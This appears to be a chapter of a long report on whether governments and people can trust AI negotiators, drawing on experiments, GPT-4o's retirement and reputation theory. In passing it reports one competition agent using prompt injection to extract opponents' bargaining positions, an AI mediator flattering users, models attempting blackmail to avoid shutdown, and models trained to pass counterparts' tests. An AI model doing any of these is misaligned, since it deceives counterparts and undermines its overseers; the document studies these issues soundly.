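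*Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) found a more favourable expectation of AI. Participants chose numbers in a game won by whoever comes closest to a fixed fraction of the average. If the fraction is two thirds and everyone else picks 50, the best choice is about 33. If everyone reasons that far, the best choice is about 22, and so on down to zero, the only choice that works when all players reason perfectly. Each participant played against both humans and language models, and participants chose significantly lower numbers against the models. People with high strategic ability were the most likely to switch to zero.

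The researchers asked participants to explain their choices. Of the 11 who chose zero against the models, six mentioned the models' ability to reason. Four others mentioned cooperation, because players who all choose zero share the prize. These numbers are very small, and a cooperative player gives up nothing by choosing zero in this game.

The difference between the games may explain why participants expected cooperation in one experiment but not in the other. A perfect reasoner chooses zero in the number game, which benefits everyone who does the same. In the prisoner's dilemma, a perfect reasoner who cares only about his own payoff betrays his partner. So someone who believes AI is highly rational could expect it to cooperate in the number game and betray its partner in the prisoner's dilemma. A government that thought an adversary's AI was very intelligent would still need to know what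 goal it was pursuing.

Making an AI seem more human did not make people trust it more. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States chatted with GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, about everyday subjects such as food. They all knew it was a chatbot. For one group, it had a name, a human emoji, an informal style and varying response times. For a second, it was empathetic and asked friendly follow-up questions. A third group got a version with all of these features, and a fourth got a plain, factual one.

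People found the version with both treatments more humanlike and sent it more messages. They then played a trust game with the chatbot for real rewards and could entrust it with up to 100 points. They entrusted practically the same amount to the most and least humanlike versions, and a further test ruled out even a small average effect. Participants did not consider the humanlike version more competent or intelligent, which may be why they did not trust it with more points.

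National differences complicate this result a little. The humanlike design increased users' reported trust in the chatbot in Brazil, but one humanlike version reduced it in Japan. Each version had only about 100 users per country, so these findings are tentative.

Diplomatic history suggests a parallel. Kissinger and Dobrynin joked on the telephone, but Kissinger still assumed the worst about Brezhnev's letter. However, people in the experiment chatted with GPT-4o about food for only four or five minutes, which cannot show how attached people can become to a model they use for months.

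### An AI that prepares people for talks

Unlike making an AI a generous offer, accepting one as a mediator requires a party to confide things it would not tell the other side, and often to believe what the AI says about that side.

Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, tested an AI system on an earlier and easier part of the mediator's job. Mediators often meet each party alone before the joint session to find out what it wants and help it think through possible trades, but many skip this stage because it takes time. The system used several copies of GPT-4o. One talked to the user, another estimated the user's preferences, a third checked each reply before the user saw it, and a fourth wrote a summary for the human mediator who would run the joint session.

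Thirty-eight students imagined a dispute with two roommates over chores, guests and quiet hours. Twenty prepared with the AI and 18 with a professional human mediator, for eight to ten minutes each. On a five-point scale, average trust in the mediator rose from 2.80 to 3.47 with the AI and from 3.09 to 3.73 with the human. Both groups also became more confident of reaching an outcome that would suit everyone. The AI estimated what the students wanted more accurately than the human mediators did, with an average error about a third smaller.

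The AI was also too agreeable. It affirmed what students said in 36.6 per cent of its messages, about twice the human rate. Students who talked to it attached slightly more importance to the issues in dispute afterwards, while those who talked to a person attached less. This is a bad sign, because a mediator needs people to become more flexible. Bergen and Kraus then rewrote the instructions to make the AI challenge vague answers, and tested it on 22 more students. Affirmations fell to 16.8 per cent of messages, but the rise in trust was smaller and no longer statistically significant, so some of the trust in the first version may have come from flattery.

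The similar rises in trust do not show that the AI was as good as a human mediator, because one group had only 20 people and the other 18. A study of that size has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is large, at least about 0.9 standard deviations.

The experiment is also weak evidence that people will accept an AI mediator. The system was instructed to introduce itself as the student's mediator without mentioning AI, but to answer honestly if asked. There was no joint session, and the two roommates were fictional. The system had no information about the roommates' preferences, so it could not assure the student that they would keep a promise or warn that they would walk out. In Kydd's models, these statements are hard to believe from a mediator who only wants peace.

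Bergen and Kraus do not propose replacing the human mediator. They mention another system, the Habermas Machine, that comes closer to mediation because it drafts statements that a group might all accept. Such statements can be useful even to people who do not trust their author, as Ralph Bunche's drafts on Rhodes were.

### Warmth between machines

The largest set of AI negotiations comes from a competition that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) organised. The 253 entrants, from more than 50 countries, wrote instructions for an AI negotiator. The agents then bargained with each other in about 120,000 negotiations over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer. A different AI model scored each set of instructions for dominance and for warmth, meaning how far it called for friendliness and sympathy.

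Vaccaro and colleagues found that warm agents reached more deals but got less out of each one. The extra deals can more than make up for the smaller gains. For example, if a warm agent closes 80 per cent of its negotiations and gets 50 points from each deal, while a tougher agent closes 60 per cent and gets 60 points, the warm agent averages 40 points a negotiation and the tougher one 36. In the competition, warm agents earned more overall in negotiations that covered several issues, where both sides could gain by trading concessions. Dominant agents earned more from the deals they reached.

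Both bargainers were AI agents, so these results alone reveal little about how a person responds to a friendly machine. In a separate part of the competition, 259 people completed 1,550 negotiations against the agents, and their ratings of the experience correlated moderately with those that AI agents gave (r = 0.54). The organisers were still collecting data. Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, consider the evidence mixed on whether people respond to warmth from an AI as they do to warmth from a person. They also ask whether the benefits of warmth grow over repeated encounters as trust accumulates. The competition could not test this because each negotiation was a single encounter.

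People may discount an AI negotiator's warmth because its operator controls it. Vaccaro and Curhan point out that a researcher can set an AI agent's warmth to a chosen level and that the agent can stay warm even when its counterpart is hostile. An adversary can do the same, and if honest and dishonest governments can both give their AI negotiators the friendliest possible manner, that manner is no evidence of sincerity.

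The competition also showed that AI negotiators can be vulnerable to prompt injection, a weakness human envoys do not share. Prompt injection means putting text in a message that another AI system treats as an instruction. The agent that claimed the most value used it to get opposing agents to reveal their bargaining positions, then pressed them with a question from a popular negotiation manual. But opponents' ratings put this agent in the bottom 4 per cent for how satisfied it left them.

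### From small sums to states

Personal trust had little chance to develop in these experiments, none of which involved diplomats, high stakes, groups with a history of violence or long dealings with one named AI. The people in Osaka dealt with a program that kept no memory from one round to the next. Godazgar and colleagues kept the same players together for ten rounds, but the "AI" players were people who behaved as they liked, so the experiment did not test what a consistently honest AI could achieve.

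Godazgar and colleagues cite experiments that found a smaller difference between human and AI partners, or none, when the AI acted fairly. They also cite research in which players' preferences between human and AI partners changed as they gained experience with them. An AI may therefore start at a disadvantage that a good record can reduce.

The experiments have not settled why people offer an AI less, and how far this penalty would carry over to governments depends on the reason. People may think a machine has no claim to a fair share. If so, the effect should be weak between states, which seldom give up territory out of fairness to an envoy. People may instead expect an AI to settle for less or to behave unpredictably. Governments also act on such expectations, but unlike a player with two minutes to divide 12 points, they can check them against intelligence and past dealings.

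The size of the stakes also matters. In a game where a player can gain £1 or lose £1, Coleman's inequality makes trust worthwhile whenever the chance of good faith is above 50 per cent. For the state deciding whether to pull back its artillery, the threshold was 75 per cent. A person who thinks an AI has a 60 per cent chance of acting in good faith should therefore trust it in the game but not with the artillery decision. The fact that 62 per cent of players trusted ChatGPT with small sums does not show how many officials would trust it with a ceasefire.

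Partners were also easier to replace in the games than in a war, where a government usually cannot choose someone else to make peace with. Any two players were enough for a deal, and part of the loss for players labelled as AI came from other players leaving them out.

The games are better evidence of whether people first react well or badly to an AI. Telling people they were bargaining with an AI lowered their offers in three separate experiments, in the United States, in Japan and on online platforms mostly in the United Kingdom. This gives a government some reason to expect a worse first offer if it sends an AI to open negotiations. There is little reason to think that giving the AI a human name and a friendly manner would improve the offer.

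A recurring difficulty in the diplomatic cases was that a principal can disown what its representative has agreed. The games left this out, because the person the AI acted for could not reverse its decisions. A government could overrule an AI negotiator as easily as it can overrule an ambassador. It could also change the negotiator's instructions or replace the model between sessions without telling the other side.

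## The retirement of GPT-4o and what its users lost

Users of ChatGPT have already seen a company replace a model they relied on, with little or no warning. Many of them talked regularly to GPT-4o. Within 21 months of releasing it, OpenAI had altered it, withdrawn it, restored it, switched some of its conversations to other models and retired it.

### From release to retirement

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to independent researcher Wu's study of the later protests, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). In April 2025 an update made the model excessively flattering. Do, Yuan and colleagues note in *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) that OpenAI reversed the update within days and acknowledged that changing a model's default personality could be distressing.

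On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. During the launch demonstration, it asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy. Users protested, and OpenAI soon restored the model for paying customers. OpenAI (2026) explained that some of them wanted more time to move their work to a new model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026).

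OpenAI gave users about two weeks' notice, announcing GPT-4o's retirement on 29 January 2026 and removing it from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day, and that people could adjust the warmth and enthusiasm of newer models. If the 0.1 per cent figure counts all ChatGPT users, it understates GPT-4o's popularity among the paying customers who could still select it. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o in customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April.

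Software developers could still reach a GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, but not quite the one that ChatGPT's users had known. On 17 February, OpenAI withdrew the version that had tracked the one in ChatGPT. Wu found in August 2026 that the most recent fixed version on offer dated from November 2024, so anyone who rebuilt a favourite companion on it would have been using an older version of the model.

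### A different model in the same conversation

On 2 September 2025, while GPT-4o was available again, OpenAI announced that it would send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, even if the user had selected a different model. Reasoning models work through a problem before answering. On 27 September Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system might switch models mid-chat when the subject became sensitive or emotional.

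OpenAI had a serious reason for the switch. It considered "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" a problem that GPT-5 had reduced, and a slower, more careful model may give better answers to someone in distress. But the switch came when users were most likely to care which model was answering. Do and colleagues report complaints that it interrupted established conversations and moved people away from the models they preferred for emotional subjects.

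Diplomats can usually tell when a counterpart has been replaced. When Yuli Vorontsov stood in for Dobrynin, Kissinger knew whom he was talking to and could decide how much to tell him. As Wu points out, users of AI services typically cannot observe the settings that determine an answer, so they have to infer a change from the answers.

The timing of a switch would matter in a negotiation too. Suppose a government believes that the AI model it has been dealing with is accurate 90 per cent of the time, and that an unfamiliar model would be accurate only 60 per cent of the time. If one message in five, chosen at random, comes from the unfamiliar model, the average is 84 per cent. That is still above the 75 per cent that the state in the earlier example needed before it pulled back its artillery. But if the system switches to the unfamiliar model whenever artillery comes up, the government can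 expect only 60 per cent of messages about artillery to be accurate, however good the first model's record is on other subjects.

### What the protesters wrote

The protesters gathered on the social network X under the hashtag #keep4o. Wu collected 61,846 public posts with the hashtag from between August 2025 and March 2026, leaving out replies and reposts. The posts were in 38 languages and came from 6,270 accounts. Wu drew up categories by reading samples and testing successive drafts, then used GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to sort the posts. The model classified 57,419 as clear enough to analyse.

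About 40 per cent of those posts gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o or objecting to what OpenAI had done. A post could count towards two reasons.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| The model's style and the quality of its answers | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28.2% |
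| Wider public or ethical values | 25.2% |
| Personalised help and a history of working together | 11.4% |

The first category doesn't show how many people trusted the model, because it also includes people who felt safe with GPT-4o or grieved for it.

Nearly half of the analysed posts made a demand. In 46 per cent of these, the writers wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions, respond to users or take responsibility, and in 42 per cent they wanted access to GPT-4o restored or maintained. In 21 per cent they objected to switching and other interventions in how the model behaved, and in 20 per cent they wanted more control over which model they used. Only about 1 per cent included a request for compensation or a similar remedy.

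The coding rules may explain why demands for accountability narrowly outnumbered demands for access. A hashtag alone did not count as a demand, so a complaint about OpenAI tagged #keep4o was not counted as a request to keep GPT-4o.

People who use a campaign's hashtag have already taken its side, and Wu does not claim that they represent GPT-4o's users in general. The study covers one social network and misses posts that people had deleted. It also counts posts rather than people, and the average account wrote almost ten posts, so a minority who posted often could have shaped the percentages.

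The coding is uncertain as well. Wu has so far checked only the coding of reasons, by comparing five language models with one human coder on a sample of 200 posts. Agreement between the human and the majority of the models ranged from 0.52 to 0.80 for the six reasons in the table, and was 0.62 for trust and relationships, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. This is enough to establish that the protesters had several different grievances, but not to rank reasons that are a point or two apart.

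### Distress when a companion changes

Some users had come to regard ChatGPT as a partner. Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,506 of the top-ranked posts in a Reddit community for people in relationships with AI in *My Boyfriend is AI*. Coping with model updates and loss was one of the six main themes. Many members' relationships had grown out of ordinary use rather than a search for a companion.

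Do and colleagues tried to measure how such changes affect people. They compiled 30 cases between February 2023 and May 2026 in which a company altered or ended an AI that people used for companionship. For 19 of these, they compared Reddit discussions in the 90 days before the change with those in the two weeks after it. They used software to estimate how many of the roughly seven million posts and comments expressed anxiety, loneliness and other kinds of distress. They also used three unrelated communities, including one about films, to help separate the effect of the change from general shifts in mood.

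After a typical change, the odds of a post expressing anxiety rose by about 10 per cent, stress by 6 per cent and suicidal feelings by 11.5 per cent. These are modest shifts. If 2 per cent of posts had expressed suicidal feelings before, an 11.5 per cent rise in the odds would bring the share to about 2.2 per cent. The estimate for suicidal feelings is uncertain, with a plausible range from a 1 per cent fall to a 25 per cent rise. The software classified posts by their wording, so it may have mislabelled some mourning for a "dead" companion as suicidal thoughts.

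The immediate rise in loneliness was larger when the company offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations or keep using the old model. Advance notice made no clear difference to the immediate reaction, perhaps because the study measured each change from a single date. When a company gives notice, some of the distress probably comes with the announcement, as the surge in #keep4o posts after 29 January suggests.

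The sample of 19 cases is small, and it is biased because most changes qualified for the list only if users had visibly objected. Changes in a community's language also cannot show what happened to any individual's health.

### When a rebuilt companion counts as the same one

In 2026 many Chinese users had to decide whether they could move a companion elsewhere. In April five state agencies issued rules on AI services that imitate human personality, which took effect on 15 July. Several large companies restricted or withdrew the characters their users had created, although the rules did not prescribe any one way of doing so. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Companions Disappear*, closely read 89 discussions about this on the Chinese social network RedNote, with more than 3,400 comments and replies. Users had copied character descriptions and old conversations into other services,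 or tried to run a model on their own computers, and then wondered whether the result was still the companion they knew.

Many users tested their companion's memory. One said that a companion no longer seemed aware of their shared past and mentioned events that had never happened. Another moved a companion and found that they could talk naturally and that details from earlier conversations were still there. A companion therefore needed the saved records and also had to use them at the right moment.

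Users also cared about the companion's manner, including its vocabulary, its tone and whether it still started conversations. One user received the same loving words as before but no longer felt any warmth in them. Users often attributed such changes to the underlying model, because a different model could behave unfamiliarly when given the same character description. One user described the character as the anchor, the model as its foundation and the shared memories as its substance. After rebuilding all three elsewhere, that user felt that the companion had returned. Another user, who had been with a companion for nearly three years, doubted that copying its memories and character would produce the same companion.

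Yuan and colleagues found no combination of features that settled the matter for everyone. Their sample shows the range of tests people applied but not how common each test was.

Ru (2026), in *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships*, proposes a psychological explanation intended mainly for household and care robots. People form a picture of a particular AI from its recognisable features (such as its voice), its usual behaviour, and their shared history. After a change, they compare the new system with that picture, giving some features much more weight than others, and may conclude that it is only partly the same. Their judgement can also depend on how the change came about and whether they had any part in it. Ru has not tested the theory, but cites an earlier experiment in which shared memory alone did not convince people that an agent in a new body was the same one.

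By these standards, a company can replace a companion without withdrawing the model. Do and colleagues rated the April 2025 update, which made GPT-4o more flattering, as a low risk to relationships because GPT-4o remained available. A user who recognised the model mainly by its manner might have disagreed. Someone negotiating with an AI would have even more reason to disagree, since a model that suddenly agrees with everything is a different counterpart even if its name stays the same.

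### Who decides on a replacement

Users' attachment to GPT-4o is poor evidence that an adversary would trust an AI envoy. ChatGPT's users wanted help or company, and the model was not bargaining against them on an enemy's behalf. A government at war would try to guard against the kind of fondness that developed in the Reddit community.

The protests also resemble the diplomatic cases in that some people valued the model but distrusted the company that controlled it. In Wu's study, OpenAI's handling of the affair was the most common main subject, slightly ahead of users' experiences with GPT-4o. OpenAI could end the relationship whenever it chose, as a government can recall an ambassador. But the other side sometimes has a say in who represents an organisation, as both Cypriot leaders did when María Ángela Holguín returned as UN envoy. ChatGPT's users had no veto, but their protest kept GPT-4o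 available for six more months.

Companies have since made some promises about old models, mostly to give notice before retiring them and to store them afterwards. In May 2026 OpenAI gave 30 days' notice that it would retire GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT and 90 days' notice for o3, according to its *Model release notes*. It also promises developers notice before it retires models from its programming interface. Large organisations and educational institutions can switch some older models back on for a limited period, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4o's retirement did not mention preserving the model's weights.

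Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went further in its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), promising to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also interviews models before retiring them and records any preferences they express, without promising to act on them. The blogger thezvi wrote at the time, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, that he had seen nothing comparable from other AI companies.

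Keeping a retired model's weights makes it possible to bring the model back, but does not let anyone use it in the meantime. Anthropic says the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to their number. It made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it formally retired in January 2026 but still offers to paying users and, on request, to developers. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* does not commit the company to doing the same for other models. By August 2026 the company had said only, in *Model deprecations*, that it hoped to make past models public again at some point.

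None of these promises would give a party to a negotiation control over its counterpart. Advance notice would give the party time to prepare for a new model, but no right to refuse one. Stored weights would help only if the owner agreed to run them again. Two governments could instead agree to keep an AI negotiator on one fixed version until the talks end, except for urgent safety repairs. Each would then need a way to check that the agreed version was answering. ChatGPT's users had no way to check this, even when they had chosen the model themselves.

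## Whether a reputation can attach to an AI that is copied, updated and replaced

If two governments kept an AI negotiator on one version until their talks ended, and could check this, they would know which system was answering them, but they would still need a reason to believe it. Part of the reason to believe Ralph Bunche was his record. The reputation was his own, since people judged him by his past conduct and he stood to lose if he misbehaved. An AI's reputation might belong to a set of model weights, a single conversation, a series of models or a company, and how far its record justifies trust depends on which.

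### The sceptical argument

A sceptic could argue as follows.

1. Personal trust needs a counterpart who persists, who has either a settled character or something to lose, who can keep a confidence, and who can resist his or her principal.
2. Companies copy, update and replace AI systems, so an AI negotiator meets none of these conditions.
3. Nobody can therefore trust an AI negotiator as people trust a person.

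Keeping the same AI in place is easier than the sceptic suggests. Human envoys are also replaced, and an adversary needs an envoy to last only as long as it depends on him. The Helsinki talks on Aceh took less than six months, and GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for longer than that, though OpenAI altered it during that time. An AI can last long enough if its owner doesn't change or replace it, but the other side would want more than the owner's promise not to.

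A fixed version of a model can also have a settled character, at least in the sense of stable tendencies. Anyone with access can put the same situation to it a thousand times and count how often it lies, which nobody could do with a human negotiator such as Dobrynin. The results may not hold when the situation changes or when an opponent tries prompt injection. It is harder to say whether an AI has anything to lose, but some human envoys have little to lose either. Kydd's argument about future work implies this for a mediator near the end of his career.

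Whether an AI can keep a confidence depends on who runs its computers. Envoys do not keep secrets from their own governments, and Dobrynin reported Kissinger's request about Senator Muskie to Moscow. Inspectors and mediators promise more secrecy, and Ekéus withheld the names of Iraq's suppliers even from members of Congress. An AI cannot make that promise if it runs on its principal's machines, because the principal can read the conversation. On a neutral body's machines, it could do better than Ekéus in one respect, because the body could delete the AI's memory of the names, while an inspector cannot forget on request. The parties would still have to trust the body to delete it.

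The sceptic's strongest argument is that an AI negotiator is less able to resist its owner. Governments often overrule their envoys, but a person can object, delay or resign, as Kofi Annan did over Syria. A model can also refuse, but its owner can ask another copy. Suppose a model refuses to write a deceptive message 99 times out of 100, and each refusal is independent. If the owner asks 100 times, the chance that at least one copy complies is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. A foreign minister can also replace an ambassador who refuses to lie, but the other side will notice the replacement.

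Developers have good reasons not to build an AI that resists its owner. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Identity Is More Than Recall*, test whether an AI agent keeps to an identity its operator has given it. The agent scores well if it accepts changes the system marks as authorised and rejects changes an ordinary user asks for. An AI that disobeyed its principal would not necessarily help the adversary, and it would alarm both sides if it pursued its own goals. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, argue that AI systems already pursue goals that differ from those of their makers and users, and cite experiments in which models attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down.

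The sceptic's list of conditions is also too demanding. Kissinger relied on Dobrynin to report accurately, although Dobrynin had almost no power to resist Moscow. An envoy's ability to resist matters mainly when his government wants him to deceive. An adversary could therefore rely on an AI for many ordinary messages but still doubt it when its government had most to gain from a lie.

### What would count as the same AI tomorrow

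The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that people talk to a virtual entity tied to a thread (a conversation and its memory), rather than to an abstract model or a particular piece of hardware. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* recounts his comparison with an online shopping cart, which remains one cart even though it runs on many computers around the world. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, complains that this approach deals mostly with the mechanics of the exchange and leaves out experience. The mechanics may be enough for a negotiator, who needs to know whether the thing answering today is the one that made yesterday's promise.

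On Chalmers's view, someone who opens a new conversation without the old memory is talking to somebody else, even if the weights are identical. A single conversation thread can therefore support something like rapport, but it is poorly suited to carrying a reputation, because strangers will never deal with that thread, only with others that share its weights. Whether its record carries over to those threads is disputed.

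Arbel and colleagues treat the question as one of legal responsibility. They imagine a household in 2030 that asks an AI model to speed up its internet connection. The model makes seventeen copies of itself and consults several other companies' systems. Three months later the FBI arrives because one of the copies or other systems has used a defence contractor's network. The records list one particular build of the model, which nobody claims.

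Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification. Thin identification connects an AI's action to the human responsible for it. Thick identification separates AI agents from one another according to their goals, so that a penalty falls on the agent that misbehaved. They use identical twins, Anna and Betty, to explain why thick identification is needed. Anna gets the blame whenever either twin behaves badly. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter her. If each twin is content as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to whatever Betty did, and only punishing both will work.

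If all copies of an AI negotiator share one set of goals, an adversary that breaks off talks with one of them has punished nothing, because the rest keep pursuing those goals. If each copy cares only about the task in its own conversation, damage to the other copies' reputations will not deter it. It is impossible to tell from the weights alone which case applies, because an agent's goals also come from its instructions, memory and surroundings.

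A model's statements about itself do not settle whether a reputation can attach to it either. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) studies whether changing these statements changes how a model behaves. It distinguishes five things that a model might mean by "I", including its weights, the running instance and the model family. A model that identifies with its family ends only when the family has no members left, so retiring one dishonest version would do it very little harm. If researchers can change what a model says it is, the government that employs it can too.

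Some developers want to make individual agents better able to hold a reputation. In *Synergy*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) write that most agents begin and end as interchangeable copies and so accumulate no reputation. Their system keeps an agent's identity in its memory, notes, skills, schedule and relationships, so that the agent can become recognisable over months of use. But they also want agents to pass useful experience to new ones where appropriate. If a company copied an agent's whole history, both copies could claim the same record, and the other side in a negotiation would have no obvious way to decide between them.

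The table compares five possible bearers.

| Bearer | What makes it the same one tomorrow | Who or what loses if it misbehaves |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Every stored number is unchanged | The developer, if it has to withdraw the model |
| An instance with its memory | The same records continue, and the agent still uses them | The instance, if ending it would defeat its goals |
| The model family | The developer presents each new model as a successor to the last | The developer, whose other models come under suspicion |
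| The developer | The company keeps its legal identity, its management and its methods | The company and its owners |
| A certifying body | The organisation keeps its standards and its independence | The body, if people stop believing its certificates |

A reputation attaches most precisely to a model's weights, because the record then describes the same system that produced it, but the weights may be obsolete within a year. A developer lasts longer, and its record shows how carefully it tests its models and whether it admits mistakes, but much less about how a particular model will behave under pressure. A certifying body could outlast several developers, but relying on its approval would be institutional trust, like the trust Giddens's passengers place in an airline. UNSCOM's history suggests that such a body can also lose the confidence of the governments it reports to while its technical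 work remains sound.

### Many copies of one negotiator

Copying can give an AI a longer record than any person could build. A human envoy might complete 30 negotiations in a career without ever deceiving anyone, but that record is still statistically compatible with a deception rate of up to about 10 per cent. If copies of one model complete 3,000 negotiations without a deception, the upper limit falls to about 0.1 per cent. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) allows for this difference in its economic model of AI agents by treating the level of a reputation separately from its maturity, the amount of evidence behind it.

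These limits apply only if the next negotiation resembles the earlier ones. A model that was honest about 3,000 apartment leases may behave differently when a lie could win a war. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) warn in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* that, with one overall score, an agent can earn a good reputation in one field and exploit it in another. They propose a separate reputation for each subject. An AI negotiating a ceasefire would then have almost no record, since few wars end in any given year.

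Copies also share their weaknesses. If a trick has a 1 per cent chance of working on any given negotiator, a government with 100 human envoys, whose weaknesses are unrelated, should expect it to work on about one of them. For a government that uses 100 copies of one model, there is a 99 per cent chance that the trick works on none of them and a 1 per cent chance that it works on all of them. The expected number of failures is the same, but the second government could lose all its negotiations at once.

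Testing has a similar drawback. If both governments hold a copy of the negotiator, each can question it at length before the talks rather than take the other's word for how it behaves. But a government with a copy of its opponent's negotiator can also rehearse. It can try ten thousand opening offers overnight and, in the morning, use the one that drew the largest concession. Dobrynin had no copy of Kissinger to rehearse against, and although he studied him closely for years, he still misjudged what Nixon would do about North Vietnam's harbours.

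The negotiator's owner could limit rehearsal by sharing the model but not its instructions, including the lowest terms it may accept. The other side's tests would then reveal less, because the secret instructions might also tell the model to lie. If the owner knows which tests the other side will run, it can also train the model to pass them.

### How much of a record survives an update

Whether a model's old record still applies after an update depends on what changed, and outsiders may be unable to tell. Fixing how a model handles dates probably doesn't affect its honesty, but training it to be more persuasive might.

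A running score can hide such a change for some time. Gatta and colleagues represent reputation as a number between 0 and 1, which moves a fixed fraction of the way towards each new result. Suppose that fraction is one tenth, and an update makes a model that has earned a score of 0.95 so unreliable that it deserves only 0.5. Its score will stay above 0.75 through the next five dealings. If the fraction is one hundredth, which makes a long record harder to damage, the score will stay above 0.75 through the next 58.

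Carrying over the score but not the maturity would be safer. The other side would then start with a favourable guess about the updated model, as it might about an ambassador's chosen successor, and revise it quickly after seeing the new version at work. It would also have to watch for changes between updates. Nie and colleagues designed Synergy to learn from experience after release, so an agent's behaviour can drift even while its weights stay the same.

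Zhao and Zhao offer a way to check whether an AI's identity carries over when its model changes, though they have not yet tried it on a real change. They gave three OpenAI models the same 16 invented identities, each with a name, a predecessor, a mission and a set of values. They put 32 questions or tasks to each of the resulting 48 agents. When asked directly for their predecessor, all 48 named it. When asked to describe in four sentences who they were, where they came from and what they were there to do, only one named its predecessor, and 14 gave their own full name.

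The agents had the information, but whether they used it depended largely on how the question was worded. In a follow-up with eight identities, more explicit wording raised the number of agents that gave three of the required details from none to seven. The overall scores also depended on the judge. Claude's grades averaged 12.5 percentage points lower than GPT-6 Astra's on the same set of answers.

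Zhao and Zhao therefore separate recalling an identity from acting on it. A new version that takes over a negotiation can inherit the full transcript and recite every promise its predecessor made, but that does not show it will give those promises any weight when it drafts the next offer. To find out, Zhao and Zhao suggest giving an agent the same questions and decisions before and after the change and comparing the results.

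Alternatively, the parties could ban updates and demand proof that nobody has made one. A computer can calculate a short code, called a hash, from the file that holds the AI's weights. Changing a single number in the file would almost certainly change the hash, so two governments could each record it at the start of the talks and later compare it with a newly calculated one. They would also need evidence that the machine sending the answers was running that file, perhaps from hardware built to certify what it runs.

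Zhang and colleagues want to bind together the user responsible for an agent, the code it runs and an identity that others can hold to account. They point out that older reputation systems for computer networks assumed fairly stable identities and did not deal with an agent whose owner replaces its code. They have measured how much work the proofs add in a prototype but have not yet built the full process for producing the evidence.

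A perfect proof of version would establish that the weights were the ones the other side had tested. It would not cover the model's instructions, memory or tools unless the proof included them, so a government could leave the weights unchanged and still add an instruction to conceal a troop movement. It also would not show whether the government meant to keep the promises its AI delivered. Freezing a version preserves its faults, so an adversary that discovered one could exploit it until the talks ended or both sides agreed to a repair.

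### The price of a new name

When an owner replaces a system altogether, it may also discard a bad reputation. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed the same problem among users of the early internet in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). If anyone can come back under a new name for free, a community cannot tell an honest newcomer from a returning cheat. It can protect itself by treating all newcomers with suspicion until they have behaved well for a while, but this penalises honest newcomers for what the cheats did. Charging for names would help, as would issuing each person only one.

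Gatta and colleagues apply the idea to AI agents that sell services. In each period an agent can serve its customers honestly or run off with what they have entrusted to it and start again under a new identity. Leaving aside a few smaller costs, it stays honest as long as

business lost by starting again + cost of re-entry + stake > gain from betrayal.

The stake is a deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats.

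An agent's reputation might bring in business worth 10 a year. With a discount factor of 0.9, each year's income counts for nine tenths of the previous year's, so the whole stream is worth 10/(1 − 0.9), or 100. If betrayal destroyed the reputation for good, the agent would lose all of that. But if the agent could win back the same business under a new identity after two years, it would lose only this year's 10 and next year's 9, a total of 19. A betrayal that gained 30 would then be profitable. Adding a re-entry cost of 5 and a forfeited stake of 10 would raise the loss to 34, enough to deter the betrayal.

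Suspicion of newcomers could also deter cheating. If customers withheld their business from any new identity for four years instead of two, a cheat would lose about 34 without any stake or fee. But an honest newcomer would lose the same amount, which is the social cost in Friedman and Resnick's title.

A better reputation can increase an agent's temptation to cheat. In Gatta and colleagues' simulations, an agent that cheats can keep 70 out of every 100 units its customers entrust to it, while an honest one earns a fee of 6 each period. With a discount factor of 0.9, the fees are worth 60 in total, so every additional 100 units of trust adds more to the value of cheating than to the value of honesty. With a discount factor of 0.95, the fees are worth 120, and a better reputation strengthens the incentive to be honest. This comparison assumes that reputations change very slowly.

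A stake can make honesty more profitable than cheating. Suppose the agent must deposit 20 for every 100 units it handles, and tying up the money costs it 3 per cent a period. Cheating then yields 50, while honesty yields 54 at a discount factor of 0.9.

A government might be tempted to let its AI negotiator tell the truth about small matters for years, then use that record to make one large lie believable. Governments can do the same with human negotiators. Robert Kennedy kept dealing with Dobrynin after the false assurance about missiles in Cuba, so Moscow lost little by using its ambassador this way.

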